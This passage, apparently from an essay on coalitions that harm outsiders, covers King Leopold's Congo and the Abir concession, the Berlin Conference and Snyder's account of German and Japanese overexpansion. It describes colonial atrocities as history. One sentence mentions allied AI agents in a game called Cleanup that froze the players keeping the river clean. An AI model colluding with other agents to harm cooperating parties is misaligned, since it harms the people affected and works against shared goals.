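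Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), call Leopold a majority stakeholder in Abir, but the share figures suggest that his State owned exactly half. At first British investors held 1,880 of the 2,000 ordinary shares and Belgians held 120. The State had 1,000 of another 2,000 shares, which paid out only after the ordinary shareholders had received a dividend of 6 percent. In 1898 the investors moved the company's legal home to the Congo, partly to avoid tax, and issued 2,000 new shares, half of them to the State. The colony hands back 1,000 Abir shares in *Projets de décrets approuvant les conventions conclues, le 23 mai 1911* (Chambre des Représentants, 1911), draft decrees laid before Belgium's lower house, which confirms the size of this holding.

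Leopold may have owned other shares privately, which would have given him a majority. If he did not, and each share carried one vote, the State and the private investors could each block the other, which would make Abir a close historical match for a two-member committee with vetoes.

The State and Abir had different interests in dividing the gains and preserving the rubber. The State doubled its export duty and ordered Abir to plant new vines, at first 150 for every ton of rubber it exported and later 500. But both profited from forced labor. Abir required each man to deliver 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, or 104 kilograms a year. In 1897 that much rubber could sell in Europe for up to 1,040 francs, and the man who collected it received goods worth about 26 francs. Lowes and Montero report that men in one area spent about ten of every fourteen days in the forest.

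Armed sentries enforced the quotas by flogging men, taking their families hostage and killing people. Their employers required the sentries to produce a severed human hand for every bullet they used, to show that they had not wasted it. The records of one post listed 44 village chiefs in its prison in July 1902.

The coalition also destroyed its own source of income. Abir had rights to the forest for 30 years, so its owners had a reason to protect the vines. But its agents in the Congo usually had three-year contracts and earned most of their pay from a commission on rubber. Villagers desperate to meet their quotas cut the vines down. By 1905 the rubber was nearly gone, and the State took over the concession the next year. The allied AI agents in Cleanup made a similar mistake when they froze the players who kept the river clean.

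The death toll under Leopold's rule is uncertain. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate of 10 million deaths between 1880 and 1920, about half the population. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, describes a long dispute over such figures. Some historians accept that about half the population died. Others reply that the early population counts are little better than guesses and that epidemics killed many people. Roes thinks no firm total is possible, but says that hunger and forced labor made the epidemics worse and that the population also fell severely in many places outside the rubber areas.

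### Measuring the damage a century later

Lowes and Montero measured how people live today in the old concessions of Abir and a neighboring rubber company, Anversoise. The State had drawn the concessions' boundaries along the edges of river basins because Europeans knew little about the interior. Villages just inside and just outside a boundary should therefore have been much alike before 1892, and the economists found no significant differences in the land, the climate or what is known of earlier societies. So a sudden change in living conditions at the boundary today is probably an effect of the concession.

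They used household surveys from 2007 and 2014. With villages up to 100 kilometers from a boundary, the estimates were:

| Outcome | People just inside, compared with people just outside |
|---|---|
| Schooling | 1.4 years less |
| Household wealth | About a quarter lower |
| Children's height for their age | About 9 percentile points lower |

The average person in the sample had about five years of schooling, so a gap of 1.4 years is large. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range of about 0.15 to 2.6 years. The results hold when the economists leave out villages within 10 kilometers of the boundary. They also looked for similar gaps at the edges of other Congolese river basins, and most were smaller. They could not measure how many people fled across the boundaries while the companies were there. If those who fled were mainly people who would have prospered anyway, part of the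 gap reflects who moved.

The companies may have done lasting harm by changing who governed the villages. They killed or replaced chiefs who would not enforce the quotas. Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the old Anversoise boundary, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in villages inside the concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. People whose families came from these villages were also more trusting and more willing to share, perhaps because their families had to rely on each other.

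These estimates compare people inside the concessions with people just outside them, who also lived under Leopold's Free State, so they miss any lasting damage the State did on both sides of a boundary. Van Oost and Henriet write in *After Red Rubber* that exploitation in nearby Aruwimi, outside both concessions, was even more intense than in the district where Abir operated.

### Rival powers in Berlin

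Leopold got the Congo because stronger governments did not trust each other with it. In February 1884 Britain signed a treaty recognizing Portugal's claim to the mouth of the river, but abandoned it after British merchants, France and Germany objected. Disagreement had stopped a colonial plan, as the moderation argument predicts, but a worse plan replaced it. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, Leopold used the mistrust among Britain, France and Germany to win the territory for himself, promising to end the slave trade and open the territory to merchants of every nation.

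Suppose each of the three governments valued getting the Congo at 10, a rival getting it at −5, nobody getting it at 0, and Leopold getting it at 3, because he was weak and had promised free trade. If any government asked for the Congo, the other two would veto it, but all three would accept Leopold. Their rivalry determined who would take the territory but did not lead any of them to propose leaving it alone.

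Leopold negotiated much of this in separate agreements around the Berlin Conference, where fourteen governments met from November 1884 to February 1885. They included the United States and the Ottoman Empire but no African government. Each government could refuse to sign, so the conference worked much like a coalition in which every member has a veto. Germany wanted strict tests for colonial claims, while Britain, which already had many claims, wanted loose ones. The governments settled on a modest rule for new claims on the coast. A government making one had to notify the others and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights, including freedom of trade. The governments also promised to look after the welfare of Africans, but gave Africans no way to enforce the promise.

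Many historians doubt that the conference decided much. An essay in African Arguments cites the historian Steven Press, who describes a chaotic and opportunistic land grab instead of an orderly division of the continent. Simon Katzenellenbogen made a related point in the title of a 1996 essay, *It Didn't Happen at Berlin*. Most of Africa's colonial borders came from treaties between pairs of European governments, many signed years later. But these treaties had the same defect as the conference, because two governments could draw a line between their colonies with only each other's consent, and neither bore the cost if the line cut through the land of an African people.

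In *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2016) studied the effects of such lines by comparing ethnic homelands that a national border now divides with homelands that lie within a single country. The two kinds of homeland differed in land area and the presence of lakes and rivers but were similar in several other respects, which makes it more likely that the border explains later differences. Political violence was more common, deadlier and longer-lasting in the divided homelands. Neighboring countries often sent in troops, and governments often discriminated against the divided groups. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Africa still has dozens of separatist movements.

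The comparison concerns borders, so it provides little evidence about how much the conference mattered, but it does show that a coalition can do great harm without gaining from it. Leopold and his investors profited from forced labor. European diplomats had nothing to gain from dividing a homeland, and often knew too little to notice when they had done so. To prevent these divisions, a member who cared about Africans would have needed to know where the homelands were, as well as having a veto.

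### How Germany and Japan expanded too far

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder looks at coalitions inside imperial governments to explain why some great powers expanded until they had provoked more enemies than they could fight. He argues that several narrow groups each wanted a limited expansion and got it by backing each other's plans.

Germany before 1914 is his clearest example. Eastern landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. The navy and the steel industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. The army planned to win any war with a quick attack on France through Belgium. Germany might have managed with the one enemy that each group's policy made, but the policies together gave it three. In Japan in the 1930s, the army wanted to expand on the Asian mainland, and the navy wanted to prepare to move south toward the oil of the Dutch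 East Indies. Governments found it easier to give something to both than to choose. Japan was still fighting in China when it attacked the United States in 1941.

Groups may agree to a package of projects that ruins their country if the public bears most of the cost. Suppose there are three groups, and each has a project worth 6 to itself. The enemies created by $n$ projects cost the country $3n^2$, which grows faster than the number of projects because enemies can combine. The three groups together bear a third of this cost, split equally, and the public bears the rest.

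| Projects carried out | Gain to the groups | Cost to the groups | Cost to the public | Total for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 1 | 2 | +3 |
| Two | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| All three | 18 | 9 | 18 | −9 |

Each group would most like only its own project to be carried out. If the others will not support that, all three agree to the full package, because it leaves each group with $6 - 3 = 3$, which is better than nothing. If the groups had to bear the whole cost themselves, each would get $6 - 9 = -3$ and would refuse.

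Snyder adds that the groups misled people about the costs. They spread what he calls myths of empire, such as the belief that enemies would back down if threatened or that a country could be safe only if it kept expanding. Over time many leaders came to believe these claims, and those who did not could find it hard to back out after years of defending them in public.

Snyder finds less of this in Britain and the United States and explains the difference by how they industrialized. Germany and Japan industrialized late and quickly, which left power with a few concentrated groups such as the landowners and the armed forces. He calls such systems "cartelized". Power was more widely spread in Britain and the United States, so taxpayers, exporters, and voters who would have to fight had more influence, and open debate made the myths easier to challenge. Both countries sometimes expanded too far,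 as the United States did in Vietnam, but they were more likely to pull back.

This partly supports the moderation argument. A government that has to satisfy more of the people who pay for its wars will fight fewer ruinous ones. In the example, a public with a veto would reject all three projects. But moderation depends on whether the coalition includes the people who bear the costs, not on how many factions it has, since Germany had plenty of factions.

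Snyder's comparison is also limited as evidence about outsiders, because he counts expansion as excessive when the expanding country loses more from it than it gains. Britain does fairly well by that standard, though it ruled the largest empire in history. British voters could punish a government for an expensive war, but they had less reason to object to a cheap conquest, and most of the people Britain conquered had no vote there.

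Fareed Zakaria's 1992 review essay *Realism and Domestic Politics* argues that Snyder turned to domestic politics too soon. States tend to expand as they grow stronger and when rivals threaten them, so a scholar should first work out how much Germany's position in Europe explains its behavior. Britain and the United States were also protected by sea, which may have made restraint easier. Snyder draws on an account of German politics in which landowners accepted the fleet in return for tariffs. The historian Geoff Eley had disputed that account in 1974, arguing that the fleet and the tariff alliance were largely separate. The first of the big navy laws passed in 1898 with the help of the Catholic Centre Party, which belonged to neither side of the supposed trade. If Eley is right, Germany still made too many enemies, but less of this resulted from a deliberate trade.

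### The campaign that ended Leopold's rule

The first people in Europe to protest against Leopold's system were mostly merchants. He had promised them free trade, but in 1891 and 1892 he claimed the rubber forests for the State and shut the merchants out. Roes describes their protests as the nucleus of the later humanitarian movement. The merchants were defending their own interests, but these overlapped with those of Congolese people who wanted to sell their rubber freely.

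Missionaries, travelers and former officials then reported atrocities. Edmund Morel, who had worked for a Liverpool shipping company, came to lead the campaign and helped found the Congo Reform Association in 1904. In *King Leopold's Rule in Africa*, published the same year, Morel complained that "one man with a few partners" held power over millions of people. The Congo trade made up only about 1 percent of Belgium's total trade.

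Morel's main argument was about property. Leopold's government claimed that it owned the forests and that Africans would not work unless forced. Morel answered with a report the government itself had published in 1896. Its author, Emile Laurent, described villages where people tended their fields as carefully as farmers in Flanders did. An official had told him of a market in the southwest where traders offered 30 tons of rubber for sale every four days. If these people already owned and sold the rubber, the government had taken their property and was forcing them to collect it as a tax.

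The promises made in Berlin now allowed Britain and the other signatories to say that Leopold had broken an agreement with them, so the campaigners could attack his rule as illegal as well as cruel. Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry to answer his critics, but its 1905 report confirmed many of their charges, and the Congo became an issue in Belgian politics. Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908, and Roes judges that foreign pressure contributed significantly to that decision.

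In return for his consent, Leopold first demanded about $30 million for public works, as well as annuities for members of his family, but the Belgian prime minister refused. Adam Hochschild writes in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) that the final settlement included 50 million francs in gratitude for the king's sacrifices, and that the money was to come from the Congo itself. Buying out someone who profits from an existing harm is the same kind of side payment that persuaded member A to accept option S, but here the victims were supposed to pay for it.

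It is hard to say how much suffering the campaign prevented. In the Abir concession, the rubber had run out and the system had broken down by 1906, two years before the annexation. Congolese resistance also helped end the system in some places. In 1903 Leopold's government had limited forced labor to 40 hours a month, but it told its officials that revenue should keep rising, and the limit had little effect. After 1908 the colony answered to the Belgian parliament, which began to replace forced labor with taxes in money. Roes finds little evidence that the takeover was a turning point in daily life.

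Van Oost and Henriet describe how, even after the transfer, the district commissioner of Aruwimi led an attack in April 1910 on villages that refused to collect rubber. His force reportedly killed 167 men, women and children. Many officials had kept their jobs, and forced labor continued despite a ban. Morel said in 1919 that the transfer had brought "no change whatsoever". That seems too harsh, since officials now had to explain such killings to superiors who worried about another scandal. Roes also reports that the worst physical abuse gradually declined.

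The Congolese still had no vote when the new colony settled with Abir in 1911. The Chambre des Représentants received an agreement between the government and the company alone. Abir gave up its old concession but could keep up to 50,000 hectares if it developed the land within 30 years. The government also promised to wait at least 18 months before applying a new decree on gathering forest produce in Abir's former territory. People in Europe who spoke for the Congolese had made the old arrangement embarrassing and expensive, but they could not take part in negotiating the new one.

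### Cases chosen for their harm

Banda and the Congo are famous because so many people suffered there. Like convicted cartels, they are a selected sample, so we can't tell from them how often quarrels among coalition members protect outsiders.

Imagine 200 plans for colonial ventures, 100 from partners who quarrel and 100 from partners who get along. Suppose quarrels and other obstacles stop 90 plans in the first group, while other obstacles alone stop 50 in the second. Disagreement would then have cut the number of harmful ventures from 50 to 10. But a historian who studied only those 10 would find that the partners went ahead despite quarreling every time, and might conclude that quarrels don't prevent harmful ventures.

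The reform campaign does not correct this, because it is famous for its success, and historians could find other campaigns that failed. The comparison by Lowes and Montero is by far the best evidence here on the size of the harm, but it does not correct this either. The same State and investors controlled everything inside a concession, so their disagreements did not change at its boundary.

A better test would start with proposals, including those that failed. Governments received many requests for colonial charters and refused some. A historian could record who had to approve each request, what they disagreed about and whether any of them would have borne the cost. The historian would also need to follow each territory for some years after a refusal, because any protection from disagreement may not last. Britain's abandoned treaty with Portugal would count as a case of such protection in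 1884, but by 1892 Abir was operating in the Congo.
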